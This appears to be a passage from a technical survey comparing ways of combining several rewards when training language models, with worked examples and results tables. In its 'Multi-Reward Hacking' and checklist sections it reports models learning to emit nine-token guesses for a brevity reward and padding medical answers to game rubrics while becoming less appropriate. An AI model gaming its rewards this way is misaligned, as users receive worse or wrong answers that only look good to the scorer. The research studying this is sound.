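If every problem were equally hard, about 91% of groups of eight responses would contain a correct answer at the earlier accuracy, but only 53% would at the later one. The true shares are probably lower, because some problems are much harder than others. When one correct, tidy response appears among seven wrong, tidy ones, GRPO gives it a strong training signal of about +2.6. The reward still favours correct answers, but the model produces too few of them.

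A response could use 2,800 tokens without lowering its length score, but the model's responses still became much shorter.

### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues recalculate the weights as training proceeds. They give each objective a priority, which in the maths experiments is

log(1 + exp(5(m̄ − m))) × (1 + σ/m) × log(1 + exp(−5Δ)).

Here m is the objective's recent average score, m̄ is the mean of m across objectives, σ is the spread of the objective's scores and Δ is the latest change in m. Priority is therefore higher for objectives that lag behind, vary a lot or have stopped improving. The weights are proportional to the priorities and average 1.

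Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, format and length both average 0.9, and none of them is changing. If all the scores are 0 or 1, the formula gives accuracy a weight of about 2.73 and the others about 0.14 each. A correct response that is badly formatted and too long now beats a wrong one that is well formatted and short, by 2.73 to 0.27.

The table shows test results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of maths problems. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method, and the version used here gives more weight to objectives that have recently improved. The last four columns combine the three scores in different ways.

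| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 | 69.35 | 62.68 | 37.53 |
| DRBO | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 | 77.58 | 74.10 | 51.15 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 | 66.61 | 66.46 | 60.72 |

Training with fixed weights lowered the model's accuracy from its initial 55.92. Fixed weights still gave a higher plain average than the new method, 75.35 to 66.75, and a higher geometric mean, but the new method had a higher harmonic mean and a higher lowest score. DRBO does best on everything except accuracy and the lowest score. So whether the new method is an improvement depends on how much balance the person judging it wants.

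The plain average also counts much the same thing twice. A response that reaches the token limit before finishing loses its marks for both length and format, which is probably why those two columns are nearly identical.

The choice of aggregation rule matters less in the other experiments. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, the new method scored slightly higher even on the plain average, 70.97 to 70.49. When Llama-3.1-8B was tested on answering questions with citations, its average correctness was 65.72 with the new method and 37.42 with fixed weights, and its citation score was 85.39 and 81.00 respectively. Because both scores were higher, the new method did better under any sensible rule. These results come from single training runs, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

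### When an objective improves

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives a condition for whether a small training step improves an objective. The condition depends on covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, this time measuring the distance from the current policy π. If s(y) is the combined score of response y and η is the size of the step, the new probability of y is

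π⁺(y) = π(y) · exp(ηs(y)) / Z.

When η is small, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs. Z is then close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the average combined score, and dividing gives

π⁺(y) ≈ π(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)].

To see what happens to one objective, multiply both sides by each response's score r(y) on that objective and add up over all responses:

new average of r ≈ old average of r + η · Cov(r, s).

So an objective improves if the responses with high totals tend to do well on it, and gets worse if they tend to do badly, even though the total goes up.

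Lu and Jiang illustrate this with a prompt that has only two likely responses. One scores (1,0,0) and the other (0,1,1), where the first number is accuracy, and each starts with a probability of 50%. The covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.25. If η is 1, each step multiplies the odds of the wrong response by about 2.7, and accuracy falls from 50% to 27%, 12% and 5% over three steps.

The covariance shrinks towards zero as the model comes to give one response almost every time. At 5% accuracy, it is only about −0.045. If the developer then changed the weights to favour the correct response by one point, accuracy would at first recover less than a fifth as fast as it had originally fallen. Correcting the weights early is therefore more effective.

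The result changes if the model sometimes gives a third response that is correct, tidy and short. The table shows the same update when that response starts at 5%.

| Step | (1,0,0) | (0,1,1) | (1,1,1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 20.7% | 62.4% | 17.0% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 53.7% | 39.7% | 46.3% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 32.8% | 65.8% | 67.2% |

Accuracy falls at first and then recovers, because the best response has the highest summed reward and the update eventually reaches it. But the formula covers every possible response, while a real run samples only a few. If only one response in 10,000 were correct, tidy and short, a group of eight samples would almost never include it. The model could then settle on the tidy wrong answer before it had a chance to learn the best one.

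The condition describes one small step, and Lu and Jiang found that it missed some longer declines. In one test, a model's accuracy on maths problems fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, although accuracy covaried negatively with the total on fewer than 1% of training prompts.

### Nine algorithms, different models

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives. Five combine the scores: fixed equal weights, smooth Chebyshev and three methods that adjust the weights during training. The other four combine the objectives' gradients. One of these, Nash-MTL, treats each update as a bargain between the objectives, which differs from using the product of the scores as a reward.

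The maths test rewarded accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A response counted as clear if it had a marked final answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as numbered points. It counted as concise if it was shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the standard became stricter as responses got shorter.

They counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than random noise and more than 15% of its range while another objective improved. They tested ten methods, including one of their own, in 30 runs on three small models. Interference occurred in 18 of the 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models, but in only one of the 10 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy was always the objective that fell.

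Larger models showed the same contrast. With one of the adaptive methods, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed weighted sum interfered, and it stopped interfering when the researchers switched the training algorithm to GRPO. A method's failure on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will fail on another.

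Training several objectives together seems to cause most of the decline. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone, it finished at 0.535, versus 0.359 when they rewarded all three objectives equally. They suggest that training is more likely to stall if a model rarely gives the best response at the start. But they haven't tested their full explanation directly, because it involves quantities that require too much computation for modern models.

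On the maths problems, smooth Chebyshev improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but lost accuracy on the Qwen2.5 models. It did much worse in a test of following instructions. The helpfulness score in that test was just the word count, up to 150, so it conflicted with conciseness.

| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
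| Smooth Chebyshev | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |

With smooth Chebyshev, the model ended up giving one-token responses. With equal weights, smooth Chebyshev ranks that model's average scores below the plain sum's. So a rule that favours balance can also produce a very lopsided model, because training may not find the outcome that the rule ranks highest. MGDA, which looks for updates that improve every objective at once, got the maximum score for helpfulness but a lower score than the plain sum for following instructions.

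### Normalising each reward separately

Drift is easier to fix when it arises because one objective's scores vary much more than another's and so dominate the differences between totals. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when objectives vary independently, each objective's correlation with GRPO's training signal equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two objectives with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98.

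The MO-GRPO method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by that objective's standard deviation before adding the results. Both correlations then become 0.71. Scoring warmth from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 makes no difference, because the division cancels the change of scale.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation into easily readable Japanese. One model trained with ordinary GRPO answered in simple English, which scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. In comparisons judged by a separate language model, the GRPO model's translations beat the untrained version's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 68.8%.

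GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises in the same way and then rescales the results across the whole batch. This preserves some differences that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses, scored on two pass-or-fail objectives, and one response fails both. GRPO gives signals of ±0.71 whether the other response passes one objective or both. GDPO gives ±0.71 if it passes one and ±1.41 if it passes both.

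GDPO doesn't remove aliasing. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one objective and 0, 0 and 1 on another, their normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give these responses non-zero signals. Within each group, GDPO still uses a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how much each score varies. Among the four support-chatbot replies at (10,0), (0,10), (5,5) and (4,4), help and warmth vary equally, so (4,4) still comes last.

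Normalising each reward separately can even increase the influence of an objective that the model has nearly mastered. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and all but one are well formatted. If the badly formatted response is correct, its plain summed reward equals that of a wrong but well-formatted one. After normalisation, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, while good formatting scores +0.38 and bad formatting −2.65. The correct but badly formatted response totals −1.65 and the wrong but well-formatted one −0.62, so training discourages the correct response more.

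*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* corrects for this by reducing an objective's weight as its average approaches the maximum. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each weight by the share of the possible score that the model has yet to earn. If the whole batch had the same averages as this group, the shares would be one half for accuracy and one eighth for format, and the two responses would get +0.17 and −0.45. The method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons across several maths tests. However, its weights don't account for whether the remaining points are within reach, so it may keep a high weight on an objective that the model can't improve.

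Separate normalisation doesn't stop the easy objective from improving first either. When Liu and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped. Accuracy then recovered better with GDPO, finishing at 29.4% on a hard competition test, compared with 23.1% for GRPO and 29.8% before training. GDPO doesn't always do better, though. In the coding tests in *CorrGRPO*, the two methods' average scores were within 0.2 points of each other at three of four model sizes.

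### Changing the path or changing the ranking

Most of this evidence is about optimisation. Yuan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with PPO, using the same rewards and equal weights, so the summed reward ranked responses the same way as under GRPO. The two algorithms still reached very different trade-offs. Accuracy was 54.34 with PPO and 37.53 with GRPO, while format compliance was 53.47 with PPO and 94.36 with GRPO.

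Adaptive weights change the weighted sum from one training step to the next, but the reward at any one step is still a weighted sum, so it can't express a preference for balance. That preference comes from the procedure that chooses the weights, as it did in Xiong and Singh's series of weighted sums.

That procedure usually uses averages, which can hide unbalanced responses. If half of a model's responses score (1,0,0) and half score (0,1,1), all three objectives average 0.5 and have the same spread. Once those averages stop changing, Yuan and colleagues' formula gives equal weights, and training favours the wrong answers again.

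The experiments also don't show how much of the benefit comes from changing the weights during training. Yuan and colleagues tried fixing the weight on accuracy at twice that of each other objective, which raised accuracy from 37.53 to 45.92. Starting with those weights and then letting them adapt raised it to 57.39. But their formula can give accuracy 20 times the weight of another objective, and they didn't test a fixed weighting that extreme.

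Lu and Jiang made a closer comparison with their own adaptive method, COVER, which raises an objective's weight when the covariance between its score and the training signal falls below a target. When they instead fixed the weights at COVER's averages, the model's score for following instructions fell from 0.714 to 0.676, while its helpfulness score rose from 0.729 to 0.764. The timing of the weight changes may therefore have shifted the trade-off without improving both objectives.

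COVER worked best against gradual declines. In a test on writing short programs, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090. In a summarising test, it couldn't prevent a sudden collapse. Summaries shrank to about four tokens, and their coverage of the reference text fell from about 0.24 to 0.05, the same as with fixed weights. By the end, COVER had raised the coverage objective's share of the total weight to 68%, but most of that increase came after the summaries had collapsed.

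## Products, minima and gates compared with sums in training

Developers can also replace the weighted sum with a rule that favours balance, such as a product or a minimum. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, found that this helped a great deal in drug design. They trained language models to edit molecules to improve weak properties, such as how easily the molecule enters the brain, while keeping good ones about the same. An edit succeeds only if every weak property improves by a set margin and every good one stays within a set distance of its starting value. The model proposes 20 edits of each test molecule, and the researchers keep a successful edit if there is one.

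They started from a version of the language model Mistral that had already learned the task from examples, and compared different rewards under GRPO and under GDPO, which normalises each property's scores separately. Strict success in the table means that every property reaches a near-ideal level.

| Training | Success | Strict success | Similarity to original molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the examples | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
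| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean of rescaled scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum of rescaled scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean, which ranks molecules the same way a sum does, made the model worse and caused it to change the molecules too much. The geometric mean and the smooth minimum fixed both problems.

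A small gain on a weak property raises the geometric mean more than the same gain on a strong one. If two properties score 0.9 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.3. A small gain on the weaker property raises this mean by 1.5 times the gain, while the same gain on the stronger one raises it by only 0.17 times the gain. The arithmetic mean rises by half the gain in either case.

The smooth minimum of two normalised scores a and b is −log(exp(−a) + exp(−b)). Suppose one molecule is two standard deviations above its group's average on one property and one standard deviation below average on the other, while a second molecule is average on both. The sum ranks the first molecule higher (1 against 0), but the smooth minimum ranks the second higher (−0.69 against −1.05).

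The rescaling uses a sigmoid curve centred on each target. A weak property scores almost 0 at its starting value, 0.5 when it improves by the required margin, and almost 1 when it improves by twice that much, so further improvement adds almost nothing to the score.

Gao and colleagues didn't try the arithmetic mean with rescaled scores, so it may have failed partly because it rewards improvement without limit. Differences in scale can't fully explain this failure, because GDPO removes them and the arithmetic mean did even worse with GDPO. The definition of success also favours rules designed to satisfy every requirement at once.

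When all scores are positive, each winning rule ranks molecules in the same order as a sum of concave transformations of the scores, so these rules are not clearly non-additive either. The experiment therefore supports sums of concave transformations over linear sums, but does not show whether a rule whose ranking no sum can reproduce would do better still.

### When one reward is easier to earn

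Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found a case where both the sum and the minimum fail. They begin with a simplified model of training that has two pass-or-fail rewards, a hard one for correctness and an easy one for brevity. The system can respond in three ways:

- **Guess:** the answer is always brief, and is also correct with probability η.
- **Work it out:** the answer is both correct and brief with probability η. Otherwise, it is correct but long with probability ρ, and fails on both counts the rest of the time.
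- **Do neither:** the answer always fails on both counts.

Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. Working it out gives a correct answer 91% of the time, and guessing only 10%. But if each success earns one point, guessing averages 1.10 points and working it out averages 1.01.

The two approaches achieve both successes equally often. The rest of the time, guessing always achieves one success, while working it out achieves one only with probability ρ. If the rule is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two scores makes no difference, either single success earns the same credit. The average reward for guessing is therefore higher by

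(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (credit for one success − credit for none).

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and one success earns more than none. Li and colleagues proved that under these conditions GRPO drives the probability of guessing towards 1, even if the system works out most answers at the start. The proof replaces each random update with its average. It doesn't establish how quickly this happens, and in one of their examples the probability takes a million steps to reach 99%.

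The theorem covers the sum of square roots as well as the plain sum, because the curve of a transformation has no effect when each objective has only two possible scores. If the transformation adds the same amount for passing either objective, guessing still scores higher.

Whether this drift is a mistake depends on what the developer values. If the developer values brevity as much as correctness, guessing is the better policy in this model, and training has found it. If a correct answer is worth w₁ and a brief one w₂, working out the answer is better only when ρw₁ is greater than w₂.

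### Giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues propose making brevity count only when the answer is correct. If P is 1 for a correct answer, A is 1 for a brief one, and both are otherwise 0, the reward is

R = P(1 + λA) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, which they used in their experiments, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct but long one gets ½, and a correct, brief one gets 1. In the example above, working out the answer now averages 0.505 and guessing averages 0.1. They proved that, in the same simplified model, this gate leads to working out the answer for any positive λ if ρ is above 0.

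They also suggest a way to choose which objective should control the gate. The developer briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone and picks the reward that changes the model least per token it writes. The researchers reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will pull the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before. This procedure selected correctness in every setting, and in the maths tests the other reward changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much. They acknowledge that the procedure doesn't prove the chosen reward measures what the developer wants.

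In the main experiment, models solved maths problems and could earn a second reward for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on problems held back from training.

| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average tokens | Correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
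| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

With either the sum or the minimum, the model learned to write an answer of about nine tokens with no working. Normalising each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, gave almost the same result, 0.217. The gate lowered accuracy by about five percentage points compared with training on correctness alone, and made the responses 44% shorter.

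Giving brevity a weight of only 0.1 didn't help, partly because of how GRPO rescales rewards. On a hard problem, all eight responses in a group may be wrong. If only one of them is brief, it gets a training signal of about +2.65 whether the brevity weight is 0.5 or 0.1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight. The weight matters only when some responses in the group are correct.

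A second experiment rewarded negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems had one. Qwen3-4B solved 4.1% of problems when trained with the sum, 5.1% with the minimum and 63.2% with the gate. A weighting of 0.9 to 0.1 also worked well on this model, at 61.6%, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved only 4.0% with it, so testing the weighting on one model could easily mislead a developer about the other.

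The gate also did better than the sum in programming. Qwen3-4B was trained with an extra reward for fast programs. It solved 45.9% of the problems before training, 59.5% after training with the gate, and 35.0% after training with the sum. Many of the programs it wrote after training with the sum were fast but wrong.

### Why the minimum failed here

The theorem about symmetric rules doesn't apply to the minimum, because it assumes that one success earns more than none. Under the minimum, a brief wrong answer gets 0, the same as a long wrong one.

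That doesn't give the minimum any advantage in the simplified model, though. The minimum rewards only answers that are both correct and brief, and guessing and working out the answer produce these equally often, so the two approaches tie. According to the update formula in the proof, whichever is more common at the start would then gain on the other. The minimum therefore removes the reason to prefer guessing but doesn't add a reason to prefer working out the answer.

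In the brevity experiment, the minimum ranks the outcomes correctly. Its average reward is the share of answers that are both correct and brief, which was 0.332 for the model trained with the gate and 0.205 for the model trained with the minimum. Training on the minimum therefore failed to find a policy that scores as high on the minimum as the gate-trained model does.

A likely reason is that a correct solution of 300 tokens scores zero under the minimum. The untrained model wrote almost 500 tokens on average, so its solutions had to become much shorter before correct reasoning could score anything, whereas a bare guess got full marks whenever it was right. Under the gate, a long correct solution gets half marks, so the model can learn to reason correctly first and shorten its reasoning later.

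When the reward was the minimum of the scores for correctness and for giving a negative answer, the model could get a reward only on the roughly 5% of problems whose correct answer was negative. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why Qwen3-1.7B stalled at 38.7%, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone.

The geometric mean worked well on molecules and the minimum failed on maths, although the two rules are identical for pass-or-fail scores, where both give 1 if every score is 1 and 0 otherwise. But the molecule scores were graded, so an edit that came closer to the target on its worst property could earn more before it succeeded. The molecule model also found a successful edit for about a third of the test molecules before training, given 20 tries at each, while Qwen3-4B gave a correct and brief answer only 0.3% of the time.

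The two studies also differed in whether their objectives were equally important. An edited molecule has to meet every requirement, so it makes sense to treat the properties alike. In the maths experiment, a long correct answer is still useful but a short wrong one is not, so any symmetric rule fails to match what the developer wants.

### The gate expresses priority

The gate breaks the independence condition, which requires that a score the options share not affect how they rank. If two answers are both correct, the shorter one ranks higher, with a score of 1 against ½, but if both are wrong, they tie at 0. Whether brevity matters depends on the shared score for correctness, so no additive rule can reproduce the ranking.

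A weighted sum can rank answers almost as the gate does. If correctness counts for 2 and brevity for 1, the four possible totals are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the sum never reverses the gate's strict preferences. It differs only in ranking a brief wrong answer above a long wrong one, but that difference can matter a lot in training. The 0.9 to 0.1 weighting ranks answers in the same order as this sum, and it left Qwen3-4B solving 21.3% of problems instead of 58.1%.

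However, the gate's success isn't evidence that rewarding balance works, because the gate puts correctness ahead of brevity. It gives a long correct answer ½ and a brief wrong one 0, whereas someone who cared equally about the two objectives would have no reason to prefer the long correct answer.

The formula shows the same thing for the support chatbot, with help as the controlling objective and both scores divided by 10. The cold plan at (10,0) gets 0.5, the balanced reply at (5,5) gets 0.375 and the empty sympathy at (0,10) gets 0. With graded scores the formula is a kind of product, so it favours some mixtures of tied replies, but it still ranks the cold plan first. Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several objectives are equally important, which is the case where a preference for balance is most natural.

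### Checklists and compensation

Many of the same problems arise with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for judging a response. Developers use them for tasks such as medical advice, where a program can't check the answer. A second language model marks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results.

With this method, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones, a weakness known as compensation. Suppose a checklist for a question about a feverish baby gives 5 points for telling the parents to see a doctor urgently and 1 point for each of ten pieces of general advice. A reply with all ten pieces of advice but no referral gets 10 points, while a reply with the referral and three pieces of advice gets 8.

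Using a concave transformation wouldn't prevent this. When each criterion has only two possible results, an additive rule can only assign a value to each result, so every additive rule for such a checklist is a weighted sum plus a constant. The developer could correct the ranking by making the referral worth more than everything else combined. But in a group of responses that all lack the referral, GRPO would still reward the ones with the most general advice.

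*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how much damage compensation can do. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists using a weighted sum, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on detailed checklists written for each question, like those used in training. Appropriateness was its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers kept these criteria out of training. A language model judged both measures.

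Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers became about four times as long. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The same judge also compared the two models' answers without a checklist and chose the untrained model's answers 66% of the time. A judge from another model family chose them 94% of the time.

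The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than it changed when they rephrased an answer.

### Judging criteria together

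One remedy is to divide the checklist into groups and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Suppose twelve equally weighted criteria form three groups of four. Under the plain sum, meeting one more criterion adds 8.3 points out of 100. With groups, if the response has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the other three criteria in a group, meeting the fourth adds 4.2 points on average. If those chances are 90%, it adds 24.3. The reward therefore encourages the model to finish a group it has nearly completed, and gives it little reason to meet isolated criteria.

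The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* goes further by rewriting each group as a single requirement with a failure clause, which describes something that cancels the credit for the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Another remedy, from earlier work on rubrics, is to show the judge the entire checklist and ask for one overall score. The researchers compared these remedies on medical questions, training each version three times.

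| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Every version that judged criteria together did better than the weighted sum on both measures. Shortening the answers by 42% barely changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Changing the weights didn't help either, leaving appropriateness at 25.3.

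However, the all-or-nothing requirement doesn't seem to be what helped, because partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well. Grouping criteria also changes how the judge assesses them, as well as how the scores are combined. The judge reads several criteria at once and gives one verdict, and it may notice that a referral is buried in the text when it considers the advice as a whole. The researchers didn't test having the judge assess each criterion separately and then applying the all-or-nothing rule with a formula.

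None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The method still adds up the groups, so success in one can compensate for failure in another, and answers averaged 9,800 characters after training with it, up from 3,000 before. However, the untrained model's cautious answers left out much of what the detailed checklists required.

### Essential criteria

A developer who knows which criteria are critical can use them as a gate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one to train models that answer questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. The reward is normally a weighted sum of all the scores. It drops to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met, so additional detail cannot make up for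 a wrong answer.

This rule is stricter than the gate for correct and brief answers. With three essential criteria, a response that scores 1, 1 and 0.6 keeps its reward, but one that scores 1, 0.6 and 0.6 loses all of it. Scores on many criteria fall in a narrow range, so Yu and colleagues first stretch them within each group of responses to make small differences count for more.

Across 15 tests, the gated method averaged between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data, while rewarding only the final answer averaged between 76.4 and 77.4. The two methods also differ in which criteria they check and how they check them, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

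### Where the plain sum holds up

Weighted sums of checklist criteria don't always cause harm. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. On a test of research questions, where covering many points is part of the aim, the sum did slightly better than the rewritten groups at both model sizes (62.9 to 61.1 and 65.8 to 64.9).

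How well the remedies worked also varied by field. In science, grouping the original criteria or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Many of the science criteria required a specific derivation, so a model couldn't meet them just by mentioning the right term. The wording of the groups seems to have mattered more there than how the reward combined them.

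In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared sums with a veto, which applies hard rules as a gate, and with a rule based on the lowest criterion score. They trained three models with each reward and tested them on six benchmarks covering conversation, writing, emotional understanding, science and health. The table gives the average across the six.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
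|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum with equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum with weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| More weight on unmet criteria, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

Both sums beat the veto and the lowest-score rule on every benchmark for every model, 18 comparisons in all. One possible reason is that strict rules provide less training signal. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged a whole medical checklist into a single pass-or-fail requirement, all the responses in about two thirds of the groups got the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups.

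These results don't show that the sums avoided compensation. Huang and colleagues measured overall benchmark scores. Their health test also supplied the coverage score in the medical study, where training on the sum looked like an improvement too. The damage in that study appeared in appropriateness, and Huang and colleagues didn't report a separate measure like it.

### More weight on unmet criteria

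The best results in the table came from a sum whose weights change during training. For each group of responses, Huang and colleagues estimate how well the better responses meet each criterion, as a share P of the maximum score. They then multiply the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)². If the better responses average 90% on fluency and 50% on following a difficult instruction, the multipliers are about 0.01 and 0.25. With equal starting weights, following the instruction then counts about 25 times as much as fluency.

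Like other adaptive weights, these emphasize whatever the model is currently doing badly, but the reward within each group is still a weighted sum. On general tasks, Qwen3-8B's average score on the hardest criteria rose from 2.87 out of 10 before training to 4.82 with fixed weights and 5.18 with changing ones. Its scores on the easiest criteria were almost the same with both, at 9.45 and 9.44. Its responses were about a quarter shorter with the changing weights.

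Changing the weights during training seems to be essential. When the researchers calculated the weights once at the start and kept them fixed, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks. It averaged 48.6 when the weights kept changing, and 46.1 with equal weights throughout.

### Limiting how much one criterion can contribute

Compensation can also happen because the judge is much more confident about some criteria than others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion by the logarithm of the odds the judge gives to "yes" over "no". One very confident verdict can then outweigh several less confident ones. For example, a response with scores of 20, −4 and −4 totals 12 and beats a response with three scores of 3, which totals 9.

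They solve this by limiting the scores before adding them. For each group of responses, they divide all the scores into a high cluster and a low cluster and find the median of each. They lower any score above the upper median to that median, and raise any score below the lower median to that median. If the medians were 5 and −5, the first response's total would fall to −3 and the second's would stay at 9.

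This rule is additive within each group, but it isn't concave, because it flattens very low scores as well as very high ones. It therefore limits how much an excellent score can make up for a poor one, but it also stops a terrible score from lowering the total more than a poor one does.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B three times with each reward on writing tasks that had 31 or 32 criteria. The model's average score on a separate writing test was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw sum and 52.2 with the limits. Converting each score into a probability before adding gave 48.5, so a better additive rule can improve noticeably on the raw sum without a minimum or gate.

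The limits also ranked responses more accurately than the raw sum in the main tests, but the researchers defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response met. By that definition, a reply with ten minor pieces of advice is better than one with an urgent referral and three pieces of advice, so those tests can't detect compensation.

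## Testing whether people and models favour balance

The training experiments mostly relied on an assumed definition of a good response. Before choosing between a plain sum, a curved sum and a minimum, a developer could use two short tests to find out how the evaluator (whoever judges the responses) ranks responses. Neither test requires training a model.

### Lowering the even option

The first test starts with two lopsided replies that the evaluator finds equally good, such as the cold plan, which scores (10,0) for help and warmth, and the empty sympathy, which scores (0,10). The developer then offers an even reply at (5,5). If the evaluator prefers it, the developer offers (4,4), then (3,3), and so on until the evaluator finds the even reply only as good as the lopsided ones.

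If an evaluator prefers (5,5) to both extremes, no weighted sum of these scores can represent that preference. Finding all three replies equally good is no evidence against a weighted sum.

A preference for (5,5) doesn't rule out additive rules. Under a power mean with p above zero, the extremes, (10,0) and (0,10), are as good as an even reply that scores 10 × (½)^(1/p) on both objectives. The score at which the evaluator stops preferring the even reply therefore gives an estimate of p.

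| Even reply as good as the extremes | Exponent p |
|---|---|
| (5,5) | 1 |
| (4,4) | 0.76 |
| (2.5,2.5) | 0.5 |
| (1,1) | 0.3 |
| (0,0) | 0 or lower |

Each value of p in the first four rows gives an additive rule. Someone who goes down to (0,0) might be using the product or the minimum. The developer would need less extreme pairs, such as (9,1) and (1,9), to tell which.

### Changing a score that both replies share

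The second test checks the independence condition, under which a score that two replies share can't affect which of them ranks higher. It needs a third objective, such as brevity. The developer finds two replies that are equally brief and about equally good, changes the brevity of both by the same amount, and asks again which is better.

Suppose an evaluator follows the gap rule, which subtracts half the difference between the highest and lowest scores from the total. Replies at (5,5,5) and (4,8,5) then tie at 15. If brevity, the third score, rises to 10 in both, the first reply gets 17.5 and the second 19. Under an additive rule, they would stay tied. Ties are hard to establish with real people, so a complete reversal is more convincing evidence. No additive rule can favour the first reply at one level of brevity and the second at another.

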